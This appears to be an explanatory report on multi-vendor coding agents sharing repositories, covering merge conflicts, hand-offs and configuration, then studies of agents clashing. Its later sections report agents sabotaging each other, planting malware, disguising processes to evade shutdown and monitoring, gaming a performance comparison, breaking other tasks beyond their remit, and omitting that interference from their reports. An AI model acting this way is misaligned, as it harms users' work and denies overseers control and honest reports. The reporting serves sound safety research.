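# Safety risks when AI agents from different vendors edit the same files

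## When do agents from different vendors work on the same files?

A coding agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex, GitHub sells Copilot, and there are dozens of others. Many software projects now use more than one. One company's agent then reads, runs and builds on code written by another company's agent, although the two companies trained their models separately and put different limits on them. This creates safety problems because agents can undo each other's work, miss the same bug, pick up each other's bad habits, or together finish a job that one of them alone would have refused.

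### How an agent changes code

*Agentic Much* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model running in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a task as text and replies with text. If the reply requests a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, the surrounding software (the harness) runs it, sometimes after asking the user for permission. The harness adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is done. Because the model can't access the disk directly, hard limits on what an agent does must be enforced outside the model, usually in the harness. But anything the harness reads from a file goes into the same transcript as the user's request, including text that another agent wrote.

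For example, a tennis club might have a small web service that members use to book courts. The service's files are in a repository, a directory with a history recorded by a program called Git. Each saved step in that history is a commit. A branch is a separate line of commits, so a developer can rework the booking code on a branch while the main version keeps running. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request on GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, to propose merging the branch into the main version. Others can comment on the pull request before the merge combines the two. The repository also holds automated tests, short programs that call the service and check the result. One test tries to book court 2 for ten o'clock twice and fails if the second booking goes through.

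Some files exist only for the agents. An instruction file explains in plain language how to work on the project. The club's file includes lines such as "run the tests before every commit" and "store all times in UTC". The harness gives the model this text when a session starts, but the model might not follow it. A settings file holds structured options for the harness, including which actions an agent may take without asking. The club's settings file lets the agent run the tests freely and blocks access to the file that holds the payment password. Such a block stops the action regardless of the model's output, as long as the harness enforces it properly.

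### Three arrangements

Suppose the club's developers use two agents, A and B, from different vendors. In the simplest case, the agents work at the same time on separate branches. Agent A adds time zones to the booking code while agent B adds a way to cancel. Both have to edit `bookings.py`, and neither can see the other's branch unless someone provides it. Their changes may conflict at the merge, or later, when the new cancellation code compares a time that has a zone with one that doesn't.

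Agent B may instead continue work that agent A began. For example, a developer might use up the month's allowance for A halfway through the time-zone work and open the same branch with B. B can read A's code, tests and any notes A left in the repository, but not the conversation in which the developer explained why summer bookings looked an hour off. If A deleted a failing test, B starts with a passing test suite and may not know that a test was removed.

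B may instead review A's work by reading the pull request, commenting, and perhaps recommending a merge. B can then influence the main version without editing any files. B's review matters more when no person also checks the change, which is often the case. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of agents' public output, sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from August 2026, excluding small personal repositories. For 56% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change.

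### What differs between vendors and what does not

Each vendor trains its model with its own methods and sets its own policy on what the model should refuse. One model may agree to write a script that probes the club's login page for weaknesses, while another may decline. Some harnesses can also run any command in a terminal, as Robbes and colleagues note, while others work in restricted environments, and each tool has its own permission settings.

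*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists the files that each of five agents reads, based on the agents' documentation. Claude Code later began to read the common format AGENTS.md too, on 18 September 2026 (Zarzycki, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 2026). Amplifying and Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, both describe the different marks that agents leave on their work.

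| Agent | Instruction file | Settings | Mark on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, now also AGENTS.md | .claude/settings.json | signs commits by default |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | .codex/config.toml | does not sign commits |
| GitHub Copilot | .github/copilot-instructions.md, also AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md | on GitHub's website, outside the repository | has its own bot account |
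| Cursor | AGENTS.md | .cursor/cli.json | signed almost nothing before February 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | .gemini/settings.json | does not sign by default |

Projects are converging on shared instructions for agents from different vendors. Zarzycki examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found 2,388 with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. Only 598 of those kept separate content in each file, and in most of the others one file pointed to the other. The club's rule about UTC therefore probably reaches both agents, but its block on the payment password may not. A block written in Claude Code's settings file restricts Claude Code, but Codex, started in the same directory, can do whatever its own settings permit.

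The marks that agents leave on their commits help developers find out which agent wrote a faulty line. But a commit made by Codex on a developer's machine can look exactly like the developer's own work, and Robbes and colleagues point out that users can turn off the marks in agents that do add them.

Despite these differences, the agents have a lot in common. Their makers train them on much of the same public code, and inside the repository they all work from the same specification, tests and old code. If the club's specification doesn't say whether a booking that ends at eleven blocks the eleven o'clock slot, both agents have to guess, and any gap in the tests affects both. This is one reason to expect that agents from different vendors will sometimes make the same mistake.

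### How common mixing is

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) gives the most direct count of how often different agents work in the same repository at the same time. It covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 2,807 public repositories. Of these pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as at least one other agent-written pull request in the same repository. But only 2,896 of the 580,913 overlapping pairs (0.5%) involved two different agents. These cross-agent pairs came from 122 repositories, and about half of the pairs were between Cursor and Codex.

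The 0.5% figure makes mixing look rarer than it was, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of open pull requests. A repository in which one agent has 400 pull requests open contributes 79,800 same-agent pairs. If a second vendor's agent then opens one pull request, it adds 400 cross-agent pairs, only about 0.5% of the total, even though each of the original 400 is now paired with one from another vendor. In the real data, ten repositories supplied 91.4% of all pairs. Counting repositories is a better measure. Of the 1,129 repositories with any overlapping pair, 122, or about one in nine, had a cross-agent pair.

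Counting only pull requests that are open at the same time also misses agents that work in the same repository at different times. Russo, working from the same dataset, found that 8.3% of the repositories received pull requests from two or more of the five agents at some point, nearly twice the share in which Xu and colleagues found them open together. Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening, so the club's two agents could both rewrite `bookings.py` on the same afternoon without overlapping, and they would not be counted as a pair.

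The count leaves out other kinds of mixing. An agent that reviews a pull request doesn't open one of its own, and an agent that continues another's branch may not either. Sessions on a developer's own machine often leave no public trace, and a study of public repositories can't include private company code. Xu and colleagues also caution that the dataset's makers collected each agent's pull requests separately, which may have lowered the number of mixed pairs.

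The data are also old, covering December 2024 to July 2025. Claude Code accounts for only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests. In late November 2026, Amplifying estimated that 1.9 million pull requests carrying Claude Code's mark were appearing on public GitHub every week. Agent use overall has also grown. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats this as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. Neither source breaks its figures down by how many vendors' agents share a repository.

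The traces that tools leave in a project give more recent but less direct evidence of mixing. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for such traces in February 2026 and found 26,883 that had adopted at least one agent. A third of these had adopted two or more, most often Claude Code together with Copilot, and 1,467 had adopted four or more. Galster and colleagues found much less mixing. Of 2,853 repositories set up for agents, 10.3% had configuration for two tools and 1.8% for three or more. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted tools. Robbes and colleagues also looked at signatures in commits, and they appear to count AGENTS.md as a separate tool, so a project with only an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md could count as mixed. Galster and colleagues put projects with only an AGENTS.md in a separate category.

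Somewhere between an eighth and a third of the projects that use agents had prepared for more than one by early 2026. This does not establish that different agents edited the same files, because two developers may each have set up a preferred tool and worked on separate files, or one tool may have replaced another. Preparation for multiple agents is also becoming harder to detect, because a single AGENTS.md now serves both Claude Code and Codex.

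### Products that put several vendors' agents in one repository

GitHub now offers all three arrangements as ordinary features under the name Agent HQ. Before the agents arrived, VentureBeat listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI among the companies whose agents would join Copilot within a single subscription. By mid-2026, GitHub's documentation covered Claude and Codex, which were still in public preview. According to GitHub's *Pick your agent*, developers can run the agents in parallel on one repository and receive the results as draft pull requests and comments. A developer can also have one agent continue another's work, either by naming the second agent in a comment on an existing pull request and asking for changes, or by passing a session from one agent to another in VS Code. Claude can comment on pull requests as well as commit code, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub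 enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows*, so it can also act as a reviewer.

GitHub extended Claude and Codex to more customers in February 2026 and described memory and repository instructions that all three agents share (GitHub, 2026). This gives the agents a way to pass information other than through the code, since what one session stores may appear in another vendor's session.

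Sharing a platform also puts the agents under common controls. Agents inside GitHub work under the identity checks, branch permissions and audit logs that companies already use for their staff, whereas standalone tools typically receive broad access to the whole repository, according to VentureBeat. GitHub scans what Claude and Codex write for security flaws, exposed passwords and dangerous dependencies before it finalises a pull request. GitHub's Agentic Workflows product, which runs agents inside the system that tests each change, gives them read-only access by default and leaves writing to separate jobs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much of the protection depends on how each team configures its workflows.

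Models can now also be mixed within a single task. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) added a preview feature to VS Code that runs several models and harnesses on the same task, uses a judge model to recommend one result, and can combine ideas from the others. GitHub launched Copilot Fusion the same day, which chooses a model or a mix of models for each step of a task (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). With a system like that, the agent's name may no longer show which vendor's model wrote a given line.

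None of this applies to the simplest case, in which a developer opens Claude Code in one terminal window and Codex in another, both in the club's directory. The account policies that control agents in GitHub's cloud do not apply even to local agents in VS Code. On the developer's machine, each harness follows its own settings file, and both write to the same disk. Unless the developer sets up separate working copies, the agents' changes are not kept on separate branches or reviewed in a pull request, where someone could notice that the second agent had overwritten the first agent's work.

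## How do their edits conflict, and does mixing vendors make it worse?

When agents work on separate branches, git compares only the text of their files at the merge, so some conflicts stop the merge but others enter the main version unnoticed. On public GitHub, pairs of changes by different vendors' agents conflicted about twice as often as pairs by a single agent. Much of that gap probably comes from the particular repositories and agents involved rather than from mixing vendors.

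### Three kinds of conflict

To merge two branches, git finds the last commit they have in common and works out what each branch has changed since then. If only one branch changed a passage, git takes that change. If both changed it in different ways, git stops and leaves the choice to whoever is merging, which makes it a textual conflict. Suppose the tennis club's booking service contains this function:

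```python
def is_free(court, start):
    return (court, start) not in booked
```

Agent A rewrites the second line to convert `start` to UTC. Agent B rewrites the same line so that a cancelled booking no longer blocks the court. The club needs both changes, but git can't combine them and reports a conflict. Resolving it takes time, but at least somebody learns of the problem.

Git does not detect build conflicts. Say agent A gives `is_free` a third required argument, `zone`, and updates every existing call. On the other branch, agent B adds a waiting list in a new file, `waitlist.py`, which calls `is_free(court, start)`. The agents changed different passages, so the merge succeeds, but the merged program contains a call with a missing argument. A Go or Java compiler would reject that call, whereas Python doesn't check the arguments until the call runs. Unless the club runs a type checker,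 or a test that reaches the call, the error appears when the first member tries to join the waiting list.

A semantic conflict gets past the compiler as well. The service records each booking's `length` in hours. Agent A switches to minutes to allow half-hour bookings, while agent B writes an invoice page that multiplies `length` by the hourly price of £8. Both agents' code treats `length` as a plain number, so nothing crashes, but a member who plays for an hour gets a bill for £480. Agent B's tests pass too, because B wrote them for bookings of length 1. Only a test that makes a booking with A's code and bills it with B's would show the mistake.

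### Conflicts that merge cleanly

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of programming tasks to study such conflicts. In some pairs, both tasks required changes to the same code that git could not merge, although one careful solution could satisfy both. In the others, the agents had to agree on an interface, such as whether a lookup function returns a list or a dictionary. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8, given both tasks at once, solved 62% of the same-code pairs and 86% of the interface pairs. Two such agents working in parallel, each with one task and unaware of the other, solved 16% and 57%.

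Git detected most incompatible edits in the same-code tasks but missed many in the interface tasks. In 58% of the same-code failures, each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked, and git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases. In 53% of the interface failures, the halves merged cleanly but then broke because a name, a signature or the shape of the data didn't match.

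Results improved to 54% and 77% when the second agent started from the first agent's finished work. But a hand-off involves no merge, so git reports nothing if the second agent replaces what the first one wrote. In the same-code tasks, the second agent did this in 23% of hand-offs. Giving the second agent the edit history raised the share of hand-offs with overwritten work from 15% to 30%. Judging from the transcripts, agents seem to have compared the earlier edits with their own task and discarded them as failed attempts at it.

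A clean merge can even lose code. In a case from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent added two functions to a module while another rewrote a class in the same region. The merge produced no conflicts, but the functions were missing from the result, and the program crashed when it tried to import one of them.

It is hard to say how often changes that merge cleanly break the code. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, took 12 small functions from Django, a widely used Python web framework. A script renamed each function, added a required argument or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that called the original version. In 105 of 108 runs, both changes worked alone, merged cleanly and failed together, but the researchers had designed these tasks to fail. When they gave agents pairs of real tasks from accepted Django pull requests, only one of 834 runs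 failed this way.

Xia and colleagues suspect that development and review had already made the accepted changes fit together. Many agent pull requests are merged without a second person reviewing them, so the one-in-834 figure may underestimate the rate in repositories where agents do most of the work. Nobody has yet measured the rate before review.

A short description of the other agent's finished change prevented most of the failures in the constructed tasks, and GPT-5.5 then produced working code in 89 of 108 runs. A warning that only flags a conflict may help much less. In one example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents chose incompatible data types for the same three fields. When a model merged their code using the full documentation, the result passed 96.8% of the tests. With only the function signatures and an accurate list of the conflicts, the result passed 2 of 31.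 In the club's case, defining `length` in minutes in the specification would probably help more than an alert that A and B disagree about it.

### The merge replay

Xu and colleagues measured textual conflicts on public GitHub by merging pairs of agent pull requests that had been open at the same time. They drew 625 pairs written by a single agent and 122 written by two different agents. Each repository contributed at most one pair to each group, to keep a few very busy projects from dominating. Of the 747 pairs, 716 still had the commits needed for the test.

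Textual conflicts occurred in 48 of the 115 usable cross-agent pairs (41.7%) and in 119 of the 601 same-agent pairs (19.8%). The 95% confidence intervals (33% to 51% and 17% to 23%) do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The 167 conflicting pairs contained 1,646 conflicting files, about ten per pair. In 57.6% of the files, both branches had changed the same passage. In another 26.8%, one branch had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files. Lists of the outside packages a project depends on, a common source of trouble between developers, made up only 3.9% of the files, but about one in five conflicting pairs involved such a list. Xu and colleagues pooled both groups for this breakdown, so it does not show whether mixed pairs conflict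 differently.

### Is the vendor the cause?

The two groups came mostly from different repositories. Repositories that use several vendors' agents may be busier, receive larger changes or leave branches open for longer, and the replay did not control for these differences. Coordination between developers may also matter. Two agents from different vendors may belong to two developers who have not spoken, whereas one developer running several copies of Codex can give each copy a separate part of the code.

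The same three researchers, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, returned to the question in October 2026 in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, which also introduced a benchmark called MergeGym. They looked at the 60 repositories that supplied a usable pair of each kind. They also replayed a separate set of 5,936 pairs in which both pull requests edited the same source file and both were eventually merged.

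| Comparison | Textual conflicts, different agents | Textual conflicts, same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original merge replay | 41.7% (48 of 115) | 19.8% (119 of 601) |
| The 60 repositories with both kinds of pair | 43.3% (26 of 60) | 28.3% (17 of 60) |
| Merged pairs with a common source file | 31.8% | 20.9% |

Within the 60 repositories, the gap between mixed and same-agent pairs shrinks from 22 percentage points to 15. Only the mixed pair conflicted in 15 repositories, and only the same-agent pair did in 6. If mixing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). Same-agent pairs in these repositories also conflicted more often than same-agent pairs in the whole sample, which suggests that projects with several vendors' agents are more prone to conflict whether or not the pair is mixed.

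The choice of agents also matters, because some conflict with copies of themselves more often than others do. Subramanian and colleagues used these same-agent rates to calculate that the mixed pairs would conflict 37.4% of the time if mixing had no effect. The observed rate was 41.7%. By this estimate, the choice of agents accounts for about four fifths of the original gap.

The researchers therefore do not claim a cross-vendor penalty, but their data can't rule one out. 60 repositories are too few, and a gap of 15 points would matter in practice if it were real. It is also unclear whether mixing vendors should increase or reduce conflicts. Two copies of one model might choose the same place for a new function, which makes textual conflicts more likely, but they might also choose the same name and data format, which makes build and semantic conflicts less likely. The replay measured only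 textual conflicts.

### Conflicts with no file in common

In 79 of the replay's 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had edited no files in common. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the branches' history.

For example, agent A starts a branch in April and changes `bookings.py`. In May, a developer reorganises `bookings.py` in the main version. In June, agent B starts a branch from the main version and changes only `emails.py`. GitHub lists only `bookings.py` as changed in A's pull request and only `emails.py` in B's. But the last commit the two branches share is from April, and B's branch contains the May reorganisation. Merging A's branch with B's can therefore produce a conflict in `bookings.py`, which B never edited.

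As a check, the researchers tried to place both agents' edits on the last commit that the branches shared, without the rest of the history. They managed this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. Many of the conflicts in the replay may therefore reflect old branches more than a clash between two agents. In the example, A's branch would also conflict with the main version, whatever B did. The data do not include the main versions from that time, so nobody can tell how many of the 79 conflicts involved a branch like A's. If mixed pairs more often included an old branch, perhaps from an agent that a developer tried once and abandoned, that alone would raise their conflict rate.

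A simple rule predicts textual conflicts well. It flags a pair of branches if both have changed any of the same files since their last common commit, no matter who made the changes. On 497 test pairs, the rule flagged 94.9% of the conflicts. Its AUROC, roughly the chance that a method ranks a random conflicting pair above a random clean one, was 0.877, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing only the files that the pull requests had edited gave 0.694, and a machine-learning model with twelve measures of the branches reached 0.902. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the lists of edited files, caught 2 of the 79 conflicts in which the lists had no file in common.

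Predicting conflicts worked nearly as well for mixed pairs as for same-agent pairs, but we can infer little from this about whether mixing causes conflicts. Prediction is also seldom needed, because trying the merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a project can test every pair. Prediction becomes useful when the check takes much longer, for instance when it means building the merged program and running all its tests.

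Textual checks can also miss duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common. Two agents might each add a waiting list for the club in separate files, and git would merge both.

### Conflicts with the main version

The most widely cited conflict rate for agents comes from *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which tested 107,026 agent pull requests against their base branch, the branch each was meant to join, and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. The conflicting change in the base branch may have come from a person, another vendor's agent or the same agent. The rate therefore measures how often a pull request conflicts with changes already in its project, whereas the merge replay tested two unmerged pull requests against each other. The dataset also leaves out every pull request that was merged, so the rate for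 all agent pull requests may well be lower.

Changes of about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for changes of about 25 lines. Conflict rates also varied by agent, from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex, although developers may give the two agents different kinds of work.

Russo used this dataset to compare repositories and found almost identical conflict rates in those with agents from several vendors (30.8%) and those with agents from one (31.2%). This counts against the idea that mixing vendors makes a project much more prone to conflict. The test is coarse because a repository counts as mixed even if its agents worked months apart.

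### Experiments with mixed pairs

Giving the same tasks to same-vendor and mixed-vendor pairs of agents would separate the effect of the vendor from that of the repository, but the only such experiment on shared code is tiny. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), two agents built a financial ledger in a shared workspace where they could claim files and message each other. A model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.669 over 14 runs. Sonnet paired with Codex averaged 0.721, and Sonnet paired with Gemini averaged 0.542, over three runs each. Scores varied so much between runs that these differences could easily be noise.

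The experiment did expose a compatibility problem with mixing vendors. Gemini's harness crashed at first because the server behind the shared workspace sent messages in a format the harness did not accept. A one-line change to the server fixed this. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept crashing whenever two agents used the server at once, so Cho and Lee had to leave it out.

Outside programming, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares teams of three models playing a warrior, a forager and a miner. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than the same models did when each worked with copies of itself, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mixed teams mostly did better on the basic tasks, so total scores hardly changed. One of the six teams used three sizes of the same model. It is unclear how far these results apply to a repository.

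For now, isolation looks like a much larger problem than mixing vendors. Mediratta and colleagues found the drop from 62% to 16% on same-code tasks using two agents with the same model and harness. They saw a similar drop in all six of their other setups, which combined the Claude Code and Codex harnesses with three open models but never paired two different agents.

### Separate working directories

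Two agents working in one directory can overwrite each other's files. They can also break each other's tests long before a merge, and neither may notice the cause (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The usual remedy is a git worktree, an extra working directory attached to the same repository. Each agent gets its own copy of the files and its own branch, while git keeps a single history for all of them.

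Worktrees separate the code but not the running programs. Both agents' copies of the booking service may still use the same test database, network port and outside services. If A's copy converts every `length` in the test database to minutes, B's tests start to fail, and B may then "repair" code that was working. Developers can avoid this by giving each worktree its own database and ports. Worktrees also don't make the agents agree on an interface, and may hide a disagreement for longer because neither agent's directory contains the other's unfinished work.

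Harnesses can add their own protections. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a Claude Code session in a worktree cannot use its editing tools on the main directory, and the harness blocks commands unless it can confirm they will stay out of that directory. But if a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again before running a certain command, that approval usually applies in every worktree of the repository. Like Claude Code's settings file, these protections do not apply to Codex.

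Separate directories seem to improve results when a manager agent also divides the work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a manager assigned tasks to several other agents. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write software libraries, a single agent scored 53.1%, a team sharing one directory 56.1%, and a team with separate worktrees 59.1%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the scores in the same order were 57.2%, 55.5% and 63.3%. The manager had told the agents in the shared directory to keep to separate files, but they still did worse than a single agent on PaperBench, where tasks come without a ready-made file structure.

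Putting agents in separate directories without dividing the work between them can make results worse. Cho and Lee did this with two Sonnet agents, then combined the files, keeping the later version of any file that both had written. The average score was 0.456, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. Often, one agent's main server file had replaced the other's. A git merge would have reported that conflict, so the result shows the danger of a crude merge as much as the danger of working separately.

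### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A project at Anthropic shows the strengths and limits of dividing work among agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

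Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository, with no manager and no way to message the others. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a folder called `current_tasks`, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Breakage that git could not detect was harder to deal with. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic tests to block commits that did this.

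This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents now found different bugs and could work in parallel again, though they still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

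All 16 agents came from one vendor, but a mixed team would probably have got stuck in the same place, since the bug was in code they all shared. The claim files would be less dependable in a mixed team, because they work only if every agent follows the convention, and git does not stop an agent that ignores them.

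## What do agents do when their instructions are incompatible?

Agents can also clash when neither has made a mistake. Suppose one of the tennis club's developers tells agent A to rewrite the booking service in Go, while another tells agent B to rewrite it in TypeScript. Git may well merge the two branches, since the new files have different names, but only one version can answer members' requests at the club's web address. Each agent can finish its task only by undoing the other's work. In the main experiment on this situation, agents of every model tested began to sabotage each other, though some later agreed to stop. All the agents in a run were copies of one model, so the results are less direct evidence about agents from different vendors.

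### Three migrations of one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each run, three instances of one Claude model worked in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the Python backend (the server-side code) of a web service. The researchers told each agent to move this backend to a different language and did not mention the other two agents. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

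An agent that installs a Rust version of a server and later finds it running TypeScript can't easily tell why, because a colleague's agent following a reasonable instruction leaves much the same traces as an attacker trying to sabotage the migration. All the models quickly concluded that the changes were hostile, and the agents began to protect their own versions and attack the others. The agents were then actually working against each other, and each countermeasure gave the other two stronger evidence of hostility.

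The agents disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping competing programs, and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. Anthropic describes some of it as self-replicating malware. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. Such deception may also lead a developer who reads the logs to blame the wrong agent.

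The agents could do all this because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. An agent that can only open pull requests cannot lock another one out. The results therefore apply more to agents sharing a server or a developer's laptop than to agents in GitHub's cloud.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. Any other run counted as unsettled.

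Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

The agents could reach truces once they recognised that the others were following their own instructions. In many of these runs, they left explanations and apologies in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had hidden from the others.

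The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, so it overstates Mythos 5's restraint. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. A real team might have lost access to its own server in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that the ability to settle a conflict does not simply grow with a model's other abilities. A more capable agent can also use force sooner and more effectively.

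Besides skill, it seems to matter whether an agent considers what the other agents are trying to do, and whether it stops and defers to a person when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Deferring to a person is difficult to combine with the independence users want from agents, which includes getting past obstacles without asking.

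Mythos 5 agents don't always resolve conflicts peacefully, either. A passage quoted from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes many independent copies running in a slightly broken harness. They shut down agents they shared resources with, and some disguised their own processes or launched decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was stopping them and began to disguise their vocabulary, just as agents in the migration experiment based their defences on a mistaken idea of what was interfering with them.

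### Truces that leave out the users

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the performance of the three versions of the backend and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for criteria that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

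This is better than sabotage, but a user may have chosen Go for reasons unrelated to performance. The club might want Go because its only volunteer programmer knows the language. A faster Rust version would then be useless, and no speed test could reveal that. Agents avoid this problem if they call a truce and ask a human to decide, provided that someone is available to answer.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that developers will struggle to train agents both to accept work from other agents and to resist exploitation. Agents trained to accept such work may abandon their own tasks too readily when a group wants something else. Agents trained to resist exploitation may hold to their tasks so firmly that people find it harder to redirect them.

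### Interference without contradictory instructions

Agents also interfere with each other when their instructions are compatible. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two copies of one model prepare separate releases on a shared build system. Each agent had a written record of which release was its own, but its account could also cancel the other's jobs. If both agents acted optimally, they could finish on time without cancelling each other's jobs.

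Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, whether the agents competed for reward, and whether the prompt stated what interference would achieve. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference not listed (all versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
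| Listed, no competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Kanchi's agents had the tools to interfere throughout, but none used them unless the action appeared on its list. In the migration experiment, the agents came up with sabotage themselves, probably because they had no other way to finish the job. Kanchi's agents had a legitimate way to finish, though a difficult one. The agent that started behind never completed its own release in any of 1,247 runs.

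The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs, including those of a second test in which Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each interfered in 9 runs out of 10. When they refused, they mostly cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% of the refusals mentioned that the work belonged to someone else. A model that refuses mainly because of harm might still interfere where no harm is obvious, for example by deleting a branch that looks abandoned. The result for Opus 5.5 is also less certain, because the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

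Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a more everyday problem in *ClashBench*. They started one task on a machine, then asked an agent to do another that needed something the first was using, such as a network port, disk space or a locked file. They ran 17 models in Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, OpenCode. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the first task failed. This rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. For OpenAI's models in Codex, it was between 34.5% and 53.8%.

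In one of their examples, an agent ran into a lock file, which Git creates while it updates its records so that two programs can't change them at once. The agent deleted the lock and carried on, although another process was still using it. If the club's two agents worked in one directory, B could easily do the same in the middle of A's commit.

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in about two thirds of those they deliberately interfered anyway. When they interfered and succeeded, 31.9% of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference, so the developer whose work was broken may get no warning from the agent that broke it. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the share of runs in which the first task failed and the second succeeded, but only to 38.2%.

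The harness also seems to affect these decisions. Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the same cases in Claude Code and OpenCode, and the decision on whether to interfere differed between the two in 17.9% of comparisons. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since they ran most cases only once per setting. The first task was an ordinary program that couldn't retaliate, so the benchmark doesn't cover the escalation that made the migration runs destructive.

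### Building a game together

Anthropic also studied how agents coordinate when they share a goal but nobody has divided up the work. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 copies of one model 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in each swarm shared a repository and a message forum.

The researchers tracked the share of pull requests that the agents merged and a measure called code sharing. Code sharing is the average fraction of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files that contain more of the agent's own code. It ranges from zero for an agent that never works on a file with another agent to close to one for an agent that mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files.

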